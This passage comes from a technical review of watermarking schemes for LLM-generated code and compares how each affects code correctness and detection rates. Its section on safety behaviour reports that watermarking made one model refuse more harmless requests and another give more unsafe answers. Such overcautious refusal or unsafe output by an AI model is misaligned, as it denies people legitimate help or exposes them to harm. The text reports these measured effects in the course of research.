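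Lee and colleagues ran the first of these tests on StarCoder, an open code model from 2023. They reported two settings for the plain green list. The weaker setting had the best detection among those that lowered the model's pass@1 by about a tenth. The stronger setting had the best pass@1 among those with an AUROC of at least 0.9. AUROC is the chance that a marked program scores higher than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detection rates below are for a false positive rate of at most 5%.

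| Benchmark | Pass@1, no watermark | Pass@1, weaker | Detected, weaker | Pass@1, stronger | Detected, stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 33.4% | 29.6% | 40% | 25.3% | 65% |
| MBPP | 37.8% | 34.5% | 18% | 24.2% | 72% |
| DS-1000 | 26.3% | 23.9% | 15% | 8.6% | 79% |

MBPP is a set of basic Python problems, and DS-1000 is a set of data science problems. On DS-1000, a watermark strong enough to detect reliably reduced the number of correct programs StarCoder wrote by two thirds.

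*RMCW* (2026) tests the plain green list at δ = 2 on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Pass@1 on MBPP fell from 46.7% to 35.7%, a loss of almost a quarter. The detector caught 48.6% of the marked programs at a false positive rate of 5%, but only 12.8% at 1%. The relative loss and the detection rate at 5% false positives both lie between StarCoder's two MBPP results.

*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (2026) adapts the green list to a diffusion language model, which fills in tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. With the watermark, pass@1 fell from 37.0% to 32.5% on MBPP and from 35.4% to 34.8% on HumanEval, a difference of one problem on the latter. The detector found the watermark in 15.0% of the MBPP programs and 17.7% of the HumanEval programs, compared with 60.0% and 72.2% of the answers to two sets of exam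 questions, where the model wrote out its reasoning.

Yu and colleagues raised the bias δ as high as 5 on three open models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. On HumanEval with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, every method they compared, including the plain green list, scored a pass@1 of at least 39.6% at its best setting and at most 13.4% at its worst.

The effect of the bias also depends on how the model picks tokens. Beam search keeps several partial programs going and returns the one with the best overall score, so it can collect green tokens where they do the least harm. The plain green list had a better trade-off between quality and detection than Lee and colleagues' entropy threshold in all six Python comparisons with beam search, but in only one of the six with random sampling.

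All these results come from fairly small open models. More capable models tend to concentrate probability on fewer tokens, so the bias would probably break fewer of their programs but also make the watermark harder to detect.

### Mathematics and medicine

Mathematics written out in words seems to tolerate the bias better. In *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a green list at δ = 2 on two reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, using AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and GSM8K, a set of school problems.

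| Model | AIME, no watermark | AIME, green list | GSM8K, no watermark | GSM8K, green list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 70.0% | 69.2% | 94.0% | 93.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.5% | 70.7% | 95.2% | 94.2% |

The losses were about one point, though on GSM8K this meant roughly a fifth more wrong answers. Detection was much better than on code, with an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.98.

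Using one green list for the whole text, as the Unigram watermark does, was much riskier. At the same δ, Unigram reduced AIME accuracy to 56.0% and 57.4%, while GSM8K accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy may have fallen on the harder problems because a list that happens to exclude needed symbols penalises them on every line.

A fixed bias may do less harm to reasoning in words, because the model can correct itself. In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms*, Rieff, Staab and colleagues (2026) watermarked four reasoning models as they answered questions from US medical licensing exams. With a green list at δ = 5 on both the reasoning and the answer, total output grew by 36% to 69%. The models went back over points they had already settled, writing things like "Wait, let me rethink", but their diagnoses were about as accurate as before. Watermarking only the final answer avoided the extra output. When a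 model writes a program in one pass, a wrong token stays in the code unless the model then tests the program and rewrites it.

A watermark can also damage exact terms with little loss of accuracy. Rieff and colleagues tested five watermarks on models without a separate reasoning stage, setting each to the lowest strength that gave 99% detection at a false positive rate of 1%. The green list lowered the accuracy of Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, by only 0.7 points, but the rate of right answers with faulty reasoning rose from 11.4% to 20.9%. Errors across the five watermarks included "pentaprazole" for the drug pantoprazole and "plutonium channels" for potassium channels. As with an identifier in code, one wrong fragment turns a drug name into a different name or a meaningless one.

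Larger models did not always degrade less. OpenBioLLM-70B, a medical model, lost 17.4 points from a baseline of 73.6%, while the general-purpose Llama-3.1-70B stayed within its margin of error.

### Safety behaviour

A fixed bias can also change how a model responds to harmful requests. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) tested four instruction-tuned models at temperature 1. The green list lowered truthfulness scores on all four, but its effects on safety varied. Phi-3-Mini refused 14.2% more harmless requests. Qwen2-7B refused 7.0% fewer, but gave 1.2% more unsafe responses. The harmless requests in such tests include programming questions, such as how to kill a Python process.

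The proposed cause is the same one that breaks code. The split into green and red tokens ignores meaning, so a word that would begin a refusal can be red while a word that would begin a harmful answer is green. The first few words of a response often determine whether the model refuses, just as one wrong operator can break a program.

One remedy is to generate two to four watermarked responses and keep the one that a separate reward model rates highest. This largely restored truthfulness and safety, though the gain grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of samples. Detection barely changed. With two samples from LLaMA-8B, the detector missed 6.4% of watermarked responses instead of 6.5%.

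A programmer could generate several watermarked programs and keep one that passes its tests. This would recover some of the lost pass rate but take more computation. It would not help the detector when a task has only one correct solution, because any program the watermark had changed would fail the tests.

### What careful tuning can recover

Some of these losses may come from poorly chosen settings. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Heuristic Tuning*, replace trial and error with formulas for the best γ and δ. They start by assuming that the green tokens hold a share of about γ of the probability at each step. The watermark then raises the chance of a green token to

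$$\gamma' = \frac{e^{\delta}\gamma}{1+(e^{\delta}-1)\gamma}$$

From this they estimate the detection rate, or power, for a text of $n$ tokens. If the detector flags every text whose share of green tokens is above $t$, then

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\gamma'-t}{\sqrt{c\,\gamma'(1-\gamma')/n}}\right), \qquad t = \gamma + z\,\sqrt{\frac{\gamma(1-\gamma)}{n}}$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, $z$ is the z-score needed for detection, and $c$ allows for tokens that depend on each other. They measure distortion by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

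$$D = \delta\gamma' - \ln\!\left(1+(e^{\delta}-1)\gamma\right)$$

The user sets a limit on $D$. For each γ, only one δ makes $D$ equal that limit, so the search covers only γ and runs once, before any text is generated.

This works well on prose. The predicted share of green tokens closely matched the measured share for three small models on web text, long answers and Wikipedia. In one test on GPT-2, Wang and colleagues replaced a tenth of each watermarked text with unmarked writing. Their settings still gave 95% detection at a distortion of about 0.07, compared with 0.12 for the best settings from a grid search.

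A large green list with a strong bias does better under the formulas. For example, with 92% of the vocabulary green and δ = 4.4, the distortion is 0.08, compared with 0.33 for the common choice of γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. With this large green list and a false positive rate of at most 5%, a 50-token text counts as marked only if all 50 tokens are green. If the framework's assumption holds, that happens with 95% of marked texts and 1.5% of unmarked ones.

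The assumption fails for forced tokens, where one token has nearly all the probability and the green list therefore holds either almost all of it or almost none. About 8% of forced tokens are red, and most stay red despite the bias, so a watermarked program made only of forced tokens is hardly more likely to pass the test than an unwatermarked one. Wang and colleagues list code generation among the limits of their framework.

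Tuning still reduces the damage to code at a given z-score. In the 100-token program, the large green list gives a 53% chance of flawless code and an expected z-score of 0.20. With half the vocabulary green, reaching the same z-score requires a δ of about 3.75, and the chance of flawless code falls to 34%. But a z-score of 0.20 is too low to be useful for detection, and both settings do more damage than the common choice of δ = 2.

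Matching δ to the length of the output can recover more. Suppose three tokens in ten are completely free and the rest are forced, with the same 0.999 probability and single wrong alternative as before. Half the vocabulary is green, and the aim is an average z-score of 4, which would catch about half the marked programs:

| Length in tokens | δ needed | Expected errors without the watermark | Additional expected errors |
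|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | No δ is enough | 0.04 | – |
| 200 | 3.5 | 0.14 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 4,000 | 0.43 | 2.8 | 0.13 |

At 200 tokens, the watermark causes most of the errors. At 1,000 tokens, a much weaker bias is enough for detection, and the model's own mistakes outnumber the ones the watermark adds. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens barely reduces the added errors, because the weaker bias acts on four times as many forced tokens. A 57-token benchmark solution has only about 17 free tokens, and even if all of them were green, its z-score would average about 2.3.

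## Holding the watermark back where the model is certain

A fixed bias does much of its damage at near-certain tokens, where it adds almost no signal. Entropy-adaptive watermarks measure the model's uncertainty at each step and hold the bias back when uncertainty is low. They differ in how they treat near-certain tokens, how the detector identifies those tokens, and what uncertainty threshold they use.

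Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered their soft bias already adaptive because it rarely overturns a near-certain token. But the small risk of changing each such token adds up over a program, and the plain detector still includes near-certain tokens in its count.

### Skipping tokens or weakening the bias

The design that Lee and colleagues published in 2023 is called SWEET, for Selective Watermarking via Entropy Thresholding. It skips near-certain tokens altogether. To write a token, it does the following:

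1. Compute the next-token probabilities and their entropy, H.
2. If H is above a threshold τ, add δ to the green logits as the plain watermark does.
3. Otherwise, leave the logits alone.
4. Draw the token.

The detector recomputes H at every position and ignores the tokens at or below τ. If $N^h$ tokens remain and $N^h_G$ of them are green, the score is

$$z = \frac{N^h_G - \gamma N^h}{\sqrt{N^h\,\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

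Here is SWEET at work on a shorter version of the earlier list example, `taxed = [p * 1.2 for p in prices]`, with made-up entropies and colours and a threshold of 0.87 bits:

| Token | Entropy (bits) | Bias | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| `taxed` | 3.10 | yes | green |
| `=` | 0.03 | no | red |
| `[` | 0.60 | no | green |
| `p` | 1.70 | yes | green |
| `*` | 0.30 | no | red |
| `1.2` | 0.15 | no | red |
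| `for` | 0.02 | no | green |
| `p` | 0.01 | no | red |
| `in` | 0.01 | no | green |
| `prices` | 0.05 | no | red |
| `]` | 0.10 | no | green |

The bias acts only on the two names the model is free to invent. With half the vocabulary green, the plain detector counts 6 green tokens out of 11, for a z-score of 0.30. SWEET's detector counts 2 out of 2, for a z-score of 1.41. That is still weak evidence, since a quarter of unmarked lines would score as high by chance.

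The alternative is to weaken the bias gradually. A simple version looks like this:

1. Compute the entropy H.
2. Multiply δ by H/h, or by 1 if H is larger than h, where h is the entropy at which the bias reaches full strength.
3. Add the result to the green logits and draw the token.

With δ = 2 and h = 1 bit, the bias would be 2 at `taxed`, 0.6 at `*` and 0.06 at `=`. A gradual rule has no cutoff, so a small error in the entropy changes the bias only slightly. But it still applies some bias to tokens that SWEET would leave unbiased.

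*Watermarking Low-entropy Generation for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a related design that redraws tokens instead of changing logits. At high-entropy steps, it redraws up to M times if the token is red. At low-entropy steps, it uses a gentler base method because repeated redrawing would distort the probabilities.

*A Trustworthy Watermarking Framework for LLM-Generated Food Safety Content* (2026) still uses hard skipping. It hides a message in the text but skips every step where entropy is below a threshold, to protect key terms and fixed expressions. It holds the next bit of the message until the model reaches a step with enough entropy.

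SWEET's own results come from StarCoder and are now dated. The table compares them with results for the plain green list. Both watermarks use the stronger setting described earlier (the best pass@1 with an AUROC of at least 0.9), with a false positive rate below 5%.

| Benchmark | Pass@1, no watermark | Pass@1, plain | Detected, plain | Pass@1, SWEET | Detected, SWEET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (Python) | 33.4% | 25.3% | 65% | 32.6% | 84% |
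| MBPP (Python) | 37.8% | 24.2% | 72% | 33.2% | 55% |
| DS-1000 (Python) | 26.3% | 8.6% | 79% | 18.8% | 65% |
| HumanEvalPack (Java) | 31.5% | 9.5% | 87% | 22.6% | 88% |

Java gives the fairest comparison, because the detection rates are almost equal. There, SWEET kept more than twice as many working programs as the plain watermark, but still lost over a quarter of the working programs. On MBPP and DS-1000, SWEET also detected fewer programs than the plain watermark, so part of its advantage in pass@1 came from a weaker signal.

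### Weighting tokens in the detector

A forced token is about equally likely to be green in marked and unmarked text, so counting it adds noise to the score but no signal. SWEET's detector leaves these tokens out but weights all the others equally, whether their entropy is just above the threshold or far above it.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method*, proposed giving each token a weight $W_i$ that grows with its entropy. In the simplest version, the weight is the token's spike entropy minus the lowest possible value. The detector, called EWD, adds up the weights of the green tokens to get $|s|_G$ and computes

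$$z' = \frac{|s|_G - \gamma \sum_i W_i}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)\sum_i W_i^2}}$$

A 100-token program might have 10 completely free tokens that come out green 88% of the time, 10 partly free tokens that come out green 65% of the time, and 80 forced tokens. Half the vocabulary is green.

| Tokens counted | Surplus of green tokens | Noise | Expected z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100, equally | 5.3 | 5.00 | 1.06 |
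| The 20 free or partly free | 5.3 | 2.24 | 2.37 |
| The 10 completely free | 3.8 | 1.58 | 2.40 |
| All 100, with weights of 1, 0.4 and 0 | 4.4 | 1.70 | 2.58 |

The 80 forced tokens more than halve the score without changing the surplus. The weighted count does best because it keeps the evidence from the partly free tokens while reducing their noise.

EWD changes only the detector, so it can run on text that already carries a plain green-list watermark. Lu and colleagues tested it on programs from StarCoder with δ = 2, which is also an older result now. At a false positive rate of 1%, EWD detected 56.7% of watermarked programs on MBPP, compared with 40.9% for SWEET's detector and 11.5% for the plain count. On HumanEval, EWD detected 46.6%, SWEET's detector 45.5% and the plain count 33.1%, so EWD's weighting improved on SWEET's threshold by only about one point. On news text, all three detectors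 caught nearly all the watermarked passages.

For the same reason, EWD can't repair broken code. The programs had a pass@1 of 31.0% on HumanEval and 30.4% on MBPP, regardless of which detector was used. A team that wants fewer errors has to change the generator too.

### Where the detector gets its entropies

Unlike the plain detector, SWEET and EWD need a measure of the model's uncertainty at each position, which the finished code does not contain.

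The most accurate method is to run the original model over the original prompt and the code. This is fast because the model processes a finished text in one pass. Lu and colleagues measured 0.083 seconds for a 200-token text, compared with 0.039 seconds for the plain detector and 9.5 seconds to generate the text. Getting access is harder, because the detector needs the model's weights, which a company may not want to share, and the prompt, which a teacher or code reviewer usually doesn't have.

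Entropies computed without the prompt can be badly wrong. In the line above, `prices` is forced because the user's prompt mentions a list with that name. Without the prompt, a detector might treat the name as a free choice and count a token that the generator skipped. Detectors also sometimes drop a token that carries the watermark. Both errors lower the score of marked text. In principle, neither creates false alarms, because the tokens of unmarked text are green by chance whichever ones the detector counts.

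When Lu and colleagues replaced the MBPP prompts with a generic function header, EWD's detection rate at 5% false positives fell from 74% to about 45%, and SWEET's fell from 65% to about 43%. The 45% and 43% figures are calculated from the combined accuracy scores they report. The plain detector stayed at 35%. Lee and colleagues also found that SWEET lost accuracy with generic prompts but still outperformed the plain watermark.

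A hidden message is probably more fragile. If the detector wrongly counts one skipped token as part of the message, it may shift every later bit by one position, unless the scheme can correct for this.

A detector can use a smaller model from the same family in place of the original. When Lee and colleagues checked LLaMA2-13B's output for the watermark with the 7B model, detection was only slightly worse, perhaps because both models had the same training data.

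Another solution is for the generator and the detector to share a small measuring model. *Adaptive Text Watermark for Large Language Models* (Liu and Bu, 2024) uses one such as GPT-2, which reads only the generated text, not the prompt. Its entropies differ from the large model's, but the generator and detector get the same values, so they agree on which tokens to mark. Quality can suffer because a measuring model that can't see the prompt may assign high entropy to `prices` even when the prompt forces that token, and the generator then applies the bias there.

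Liu and Bu's watermark has two other features that would probably make it risky for code. First, it multiplies the favoured logits by 1 + δ instead of adding δ. Suppose the right token has a logit of 20 and its rival 13, which gives the right token a probability of 0.999. At δ = 1.5, their setting for the 6.7-billion-parameter model OPT-6.7B, the rival's logit rises to 32.5 if only the rival is favoured, making it far more likely than the right token. Second, the watermark marks the first 50 tokens whatever their entropy. That is a quarter of a 200-token news passage but most of a 57-token benchmark function. Liu and Bu tested only prose and measured quality by perplexity.

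Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Entropy*, trained a predictor with 130 million parameters specifically for code. It converts the tokens back into plain text, so it can work with models that have different vocabularies, and predicts only whether the next token's entropy is above or below the threshold. On MBPP, the benchmark it was trained on, it was right 81% to 87% of the time, depending on the threshold, but on HumanEval it was right only 67% to 76% of the time.

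An error on a quarter of the tokens or more does less harm to detection than one might expect, because the generator and the detector use the same predictor and can make the same mistakes. Gu, Wang and colleagues found that using it on both sides gave better code and better detection than using it only in the detector. Their main comparison used StarCoder, with detection at a false positive rate below 5%:

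| Method | Size of detection model | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval detected | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | – | 33.4% | – | 37.8% | – |
| Plain green list | none | 25.3% | 65.2% | 24.2% | 71.8% |
| SWEET | 15.5 billion | 30.1% | 78.9% | 32.2% | 53.6% |
| EWD | 15.5 billion | 29.5% | 78.0% | 29.3% | 67.8% |
| EWD, smaller model | 1 billion | 29.5% | 74.5% | 29.3% | 56.7% |
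| Invisible Entropy | 130 million | 29.4% | 78.7% | 30.1% | 53.4% |

Invisible Entropy nearly matched SWEET's detection with less than 1% of the parameters, though its pass@1 on MBPP was two points lower. It was only slightly faster, taking 100 seconds to run detection on all of HumanEval, compared with 111 for SWEET and 56 for the plain detector. The main benefit of Invisible Entropy is that an outside party can check code without receiving the original model.

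### Choosing the threshold

The threshold controls how many tokens carry the watermark and how strongly each responds. If $g$ is the share of eligible tokens that come out green and half the vocabulary is green, SWEET's score is

$$z = 2\sqrt{N^h}\,(g - 0.5)$$

Raising the threshold increases $g$ but reduces $N^h$, which can lower the z-score. For example, the z-score is 3.2 for 40 eligible tokens that are 75% green, but 2.4 for 10 that are 88% green.

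As Lee and colleagues raised the threshold, pass@1 approached that of the unmarked model, while detection first improved and then declined. To find a starting value without generating thousands of programs, they ran StarCoder once over human-written Python and estimated, for each threshold, how many tokens would be eligible and how often those would be green. The best thresholds were between 0.82 and 0.87. If they used natural logarithms, these are about 1.2 bits, and the 0.87 bits in the example above corresponds to a threshold of 0.6.

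A fixed entropy threshold doesn't transfer well between models. Lee and colleagues tried values from 0.3 to 1.2 for StarCoder, but only 0.01 to 0.2 for a version trained to follow instructions, because its entropies were much lower. *CODE ACROSTIC* (2025) also notes that the entropy of model-written code often differs significantly from that of real-world code, so a threshold calibrated on human programs is only an initial estimate.

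#### One threshold per text

Invisible Entropy includes a search that picks a threshold for each text. The threshold starts high, at 1.5 for example, and goes down in steps of 0.3. When a step makes more tokens eligible but produces fewer green ones, the search stops and returns to the previous threshold.

Gu, Wang and colleagues illustrate this with one HumanEval problem, which asks for a sum of squares and cubes. They compared thresholds of 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2:

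| Change in threshold | Green tokens | Share of tokens eligible |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 to 0.9 | 1.3 times as many | 1.7 times as large |
| 0.9 to 0.6 | 8.3 times as many | 3.4 times as large |
| 0.6 to 0.3 | 0.28 times as many | 1.02 times as large |

The last step met the stopping rule, so the search chose 0.6, which produced a correct program with a detectable watermark. According to the paper, a value of 0.3 marks so many tokens that code tends to fail, and a value of 1.2 marks too few for reliable detection.

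The example is less convincing than it first appears. The program written at 0.6 has a comment above nearly every line, while the other three have none. Most of its additional green tokens probably came from those comments, which the model might not write next time and a user could easily delete.

The search also seems hard for a detector to repeat. In a finished text with known entropies, lowering the threshold can only add eligible tokens, so the number of eligible green tokens can't fall. The stopping rule works in the example because the model wrote a new program at each threshold. A detector has only one program, so it would need another way to determine the chosen threshold.

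#### One threshold per context

A single answer can contain code, comments and explanation, and an entropy threshold that suits one may be wrong for the others. *CATMark* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sets a separate threshold for each kind of context as the model writes. It groups steps with similar next-token probabilities and starts a new group when nothing earlier is similar enough. Within each group, it computes the average entropy so far, μ, and does not watermark steps whose entropy falls in roughly the lowest $e^{-\mu}$ fraction of those seen.

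For example, if a group of code tokens has an average entropy of 0.2, $e^{-0.2}$ is 0.82, so only the 18% with the highest entropy receive the bias. In a group of comment tokens averaging 1.5, about 78% do. No one has to tune the threshold by hand, but the first five tokens in every new group receive the bias regardless of their entropy, because there is too little history to set a threshold.

The detector can't reconstruct the groups from the finished text. It computes one threshold for the whole text and weights the tokens above it by entropy, as EWD does. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with δ = 2 and a false positive rate below 5%:

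| Method | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval detected | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain green list | 74.4% | 21.3% | 50.5% | 10.4% |
| EWD | 74.6% | 81.7% | 50.5% | 64.4% |
| SWEET, threshold 0.6 | 81.1% | 67.7% | 50.9% | 65.8% |
| SWEET, threshold 1.2 | 82.3% | 43.9% | 51.5% | 33.4% |
| CATMark | 82.3% | 82.9% | 51.6% | 67.2% |

Doubling SWEET's threshold raised pass@1 on HumanEval by about one point but reduced detection by 24 points. CATMark avoided that loss and generated text only about 5% more slowly than SWEET. However, EWD, which improves only the detector, detected almost as many programs as CATMark. Much of CATMark's lead over SWEET in detection may therefore come from its weighting.

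The prompts asked the model to comment its code, which gave the watermarks more free tokens than bare code would. Detection rates would therefore probably be lower for code without comments.

Zhang and colleagues give no results for the unmarked model, but one of their failed variants may serve as a substitute. It replaced $e^{-\mu}$ with 1/μ, which exceeds 1 and rules out every token whenever the average entropy μ is below 1. The detector found no watermark, which suggests the variant marked very little. The variant's pass@1 was 81.4% on HumanEval and 51.8% on MBPP. If the unmarked model performs about as well, CATMark did almost no measurable harm.

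### Giving the two likeliest tokens opposite colours

A random split of the vocabulary wastes many good opportunities to embed the watermark. If two variable names are equally likely and nothing else is plausible, half the time both have the same colour, and the bias then cannot favour one over the other.

*SSG* (Gu, Du and Grundy, 2026), short for Sort-then-Split by Groups, removes this waste. It ranks the tokens by logit and pairs the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. It then uses a random number based on the secret key to make one token in each pair green and the other red. The method can also pair only the top-ranked tokens and split the rest of the vocabulary at random, and pairing just the top two gave most of the benefit.

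With the two equally likely names and δ = 2, a random split produces a green token 69% of the time on average. SSG produces one 88% of the time, which doubles the surplus over chance. *WaterMod* also ranks tokens by logit, but colours every group the same way instead of drawing colours separately for each pair.

SSG is compatible with the plain green list, SWEET and EWD. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B at δ = 2 and a false positive rate of 1%:

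| Method | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval detected | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 31.8% | – | 42.3% | – |
| Plain green list | 26.2% | 22.0% | 38.4% | 37.8% |
| Plain + SSG | 25.6% | 39.0% | 37.0% | 58.7% |
| SWEET | 26.2% | 29.3% | 40.2% | 53.7% |
| SWEET + SSG | 29.9% | 50.0% | 37.6% | 62.2% |
| EWD | 26.5% | 32.9% | 37.6% | 57.4% |
| EWD + SSG | 27.8% | 50.6% | 38.1% | 74.3% |

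Gu, Du and Grundy argue that SSG preserves quality because the average bias across the vocabulary stays the same. But that average is a poor guide to the effect on forced tokens. The danger is greatest when the right token is red and its rival is green, and pairing makes this happen half the time instead of a quarter. In the earlier example of 100 tokens with a probability of 0.999 each, the chance of a flawless program at δ = 2 would fall from 79% to 69%. SSG therefore seems safer when the generator also uses an entropy threshold.

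The experiments are too noisy to settle this. Across the two models tested on code, adding SSG raised pass@1 in five comparisons, lowered it in five and left it unchanged in two. The plain watermark and EWD generate text in the same way, so their pass@1 should match, but for LLaMA-3-8B on HumanEval it was 27.4% with the plain watermark and 34.1% with EWD.

High detection rates also need checking against unmarked output from the same model. With EWD and SSG, the detector caught 97.1% of LLaMA-3-8B's marked MBPP programs, but it flagged 13.6% of the model's unmarked ones at a setting meant to allow 1% false positives.

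SSG makes the detector more dependent on the prompt. The detector has to estimate which tokens were most likely before it can work out their colours, so a wrong estimate can make it count a green token as red. On HumanEval with LLaMA-3-8B, removing the prompt cut detection from 59.1% to 19.5% for EWD with SSG, and from 26.8% to 18.9% for EWD alone. Results without prompts were mixed, and SSG still helped in some of them.

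### Where entropy is not enough

Short functions may have too few eligible tokens for any of these methods to work. At δ = 2, SWEET needs about 28 completely free tokens to reach an average z-score of 4, roughly half as many as the plain detector needs in a 100-token program. But a 57-token solution with 17 free tokens averages a z-score of only 3.1.

Published detection rates can hide the problem, because Lu and colleagues excluded programs of 15 tokens or fewer, as did Gu, Du and Grundy. Lee and colleagues report that SWEET perfectly separated watermarked code from human-written code on HumanEval and MBPP once the text exceeded 70 tokens. They used a stronger bias of δ = 3 and put a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list.

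Mazor and colleagues describe an earlier watermarking scheme that survives heavy editing but needs many tokens with entropy on the order of the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a 50,000-token vocabulary, that logarithm is 15.6 bits, the entropy of a completely random choice. Another scheme can draw on the combined entropy of a long block, even if each token contributes very little, but it works only if a large enough block survives unedited. Renaming one variable that appears throughout a program could be enough to defeat it.

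High entropy also doesn't mean a token is safe to change. Entropy can be high because several names would work equally well, or because the model gives substantial probability to both a correct operator and a wrong one. If the right operator has a probability of 0.7 and the wrong one 0.3, the entropy is 0.88 bits, just above the threshold in the worked example. If the wrong operator is green and the right one red, a bias of δ = 2 then reduces the chance of correct code from 70% to 24%. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy would be only 0.47 bits, so the watermark would not be applied.

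Lee and colleagues' analysis of SWEET's output suggests that such choices are common. As they raised the threshold, names grew from 26% to 63% of the eligible tokens. Most names are probably safe to vary, but Python keywords also grew, from 12% to 20%, and these often decide which branch a program takes. A rule based on syntax could exclude keywords even where the model is uncertain.

The safest tokens to mark are also the easiest for a user to replace. When Lee and colleagues renamed every variable in programs marked by SWEET, the detection AUROC fell to about 0.8. If most of the free tokens are in comments, deleting the comments removes even more of the signal without changing how the program runs.

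## Marking code where its syntax leaves a free choice

A model can be unsure about an operator that has to be right, so high entropy doesn't make a token safe to bias. Entropy can also be low where the choice is free. A loop counter could have almost any name, but if a model writes `i` with probability 0.98 and `j` otherwise, the entropy is only 0.14 bits, and an entropy threshold would leave that harmless choice unmarked.

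Kim, Park and Han (2025), in *Marking Code Without Breaking It*, measured average entropy by type of token. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and the versions of HumanEval and MBPP with extra tests:

| Token type | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 1.58 | 2.81 |
| Everything else, such as names | 1.11 | 1.98 |
| Types | 1.09 | 1.83 |
| Delimiters | 0.78 | 1.06 |
| Operators | 0.63 | 0.93 |
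| White space | 0.46 | 0.93 |

Keywords had the highest average entropy, although they often determine what a program does. Yu and colleagues may have found lower entropy in structural tokens because they averaged keywords together with operators and delimiters.

A watermarking method can use a programming language's grammar during generation, to avoid marking tokens that have to be right, or afterward, to rewrite the finished program in an equivalent form.

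### Leaving syntax tokens alone

Kim and colleagues' watermark, STONE, takes the first approach:

1. Draw a candidate token from the model's own probabilities.
2. If the candidate is a keyword, type, operator, delimiter or white space, leave the probabilities alone.
3. Otherwise, apply the plain green-list bias.
4. Draw the final token.

The detector skips syntax tokens and computes the usual z-score from the rest. It needs neither the model nor the prompt, unlike the detector for SWEET, which biases only high-entropy tokens. Checking the HumanEval+ programs took 4.6 seconds, compared with 34.7 for SWEET.

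In the earlier example `taxed = [p * 1.2 for p in prices]`, STONE would bias five tokens: `taxed`, `1.2`, `prices` and both copies of `p`. The number, the second `p` and the name of the existing list have to be right. The model gives each of these three a probability close to 1, so the bias is unlikely to change them, but including them dilutes the watermark signal. With the colours from the earlier table, STONE's z-score is −0.45, compared with 1.41 for SWEET.

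Drawing twice also leaves a gap in the protection. Suppose that after `if`, the correct token `items` has a probability of 60%, and `not`, which would reverse the program's logic, has 40%. Only `not` is green. If the first draw picks `items` as the candidate, STONE applies the bias, and the final draw can still produce `not`. At δ = 1, the overall chance of `not` rises from 40% to 55%, compared with 64% under the plain green list.

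Kim and colleagues used δ = 1 on MBPP+ and 0.5 on the other benchmarks. Their correctness scores are based on pass@k:

| Benchmark | Correct, SWEET | Correct, STONE | AUROC, SWEET | AUROC, STONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ (Python) | 50.2% | 57.1% | 0.867 | 0.982 |
| HumanEval+ (Python) | 57.4% | 58.7% | 0.710 | 0.777 |
| HumanEvalPack (C++) | 58.4% | 62.2% | 0.641 | 0.729 |
| HumanEvalPack (Java) | 41.3% | 44.5% | 0.580 | 0.721 |

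STONE's average lead in correctness was 3.8 points. The comparison has no scores for unmarked code, so it cannot show how much STONE itself reduced correctness.

The detection results look less secure. Choi, Gao and Duan (2026), who propose a competing method in *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking*, reran STONE and corrected faults in its published code. One setting had given every position the same green list, which inflated the scores of unmarked programs. With δ raised to 2, the corrected detector caught 42.8% of marked HumanEval+ programs at a false positive rate of 1%. At δ = 0.5, the AUROC was only about 0.64, though on a smaller model than Kim and colleagues had used. Choi and colleagues also removed the check in step 2, because the generator applies it to the candidate token while the detector can apply it only to the final token. Their version therefore biased syntax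 tokens too, so its results don't show how STONE affects correctness.

STONE marks the tokens that a user can change most easily. *MCGMark* (2024) instead avoids names and values because they are easy to edit, and it stops marking after an equals sign until the next line. These rules would leave nearly all of the `taxed` example unmarked.

### Keeping the model's first choice

Grammar can prevent a syntax error, but it can't determine whether a program needs `<` or `<=`, because both are valid. Yu and colleagues' own watermark uses grammar to find the valid continuations, so its bias never favours an invalid one, but it can still favour a valid operator that is wrong for the program. CodeIP, a 2024 watermark, also uses grammar, by predicting the grammatical type of the next token. Yet when Kim and colleagues reran it, pass@1 was below 10% on all four benchmarks, despite detection AUROCs above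 0.94.

Xu, Liu and Yin (2026), in *SynMark*, use a rule that takes the model's preferences into account. SynMark hides an eight-bit message by favouring a different set of tokens for each value it needs to encode. Its normal bias is 4. It uses a smaller one if three conditions hold:

- The model's top token is a keyword, an operator or white space.
- The message does not favour that token.
- The top token leads the best favoured token by at least 2 in logits but less than 4.

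In that case, SynMark raises the favoured token to just below the top one. The model's first choice stays first, but its lead almost disappears. The table shows the chance of drawing a correct operator at temperature 1 when its only rival is a favoured token:

| Lead in logits | No watermark | Fixed bias of 4 | SynMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 27% | 50% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 73% | 73% |
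| 7 | 99.9% | 95% | 95% |

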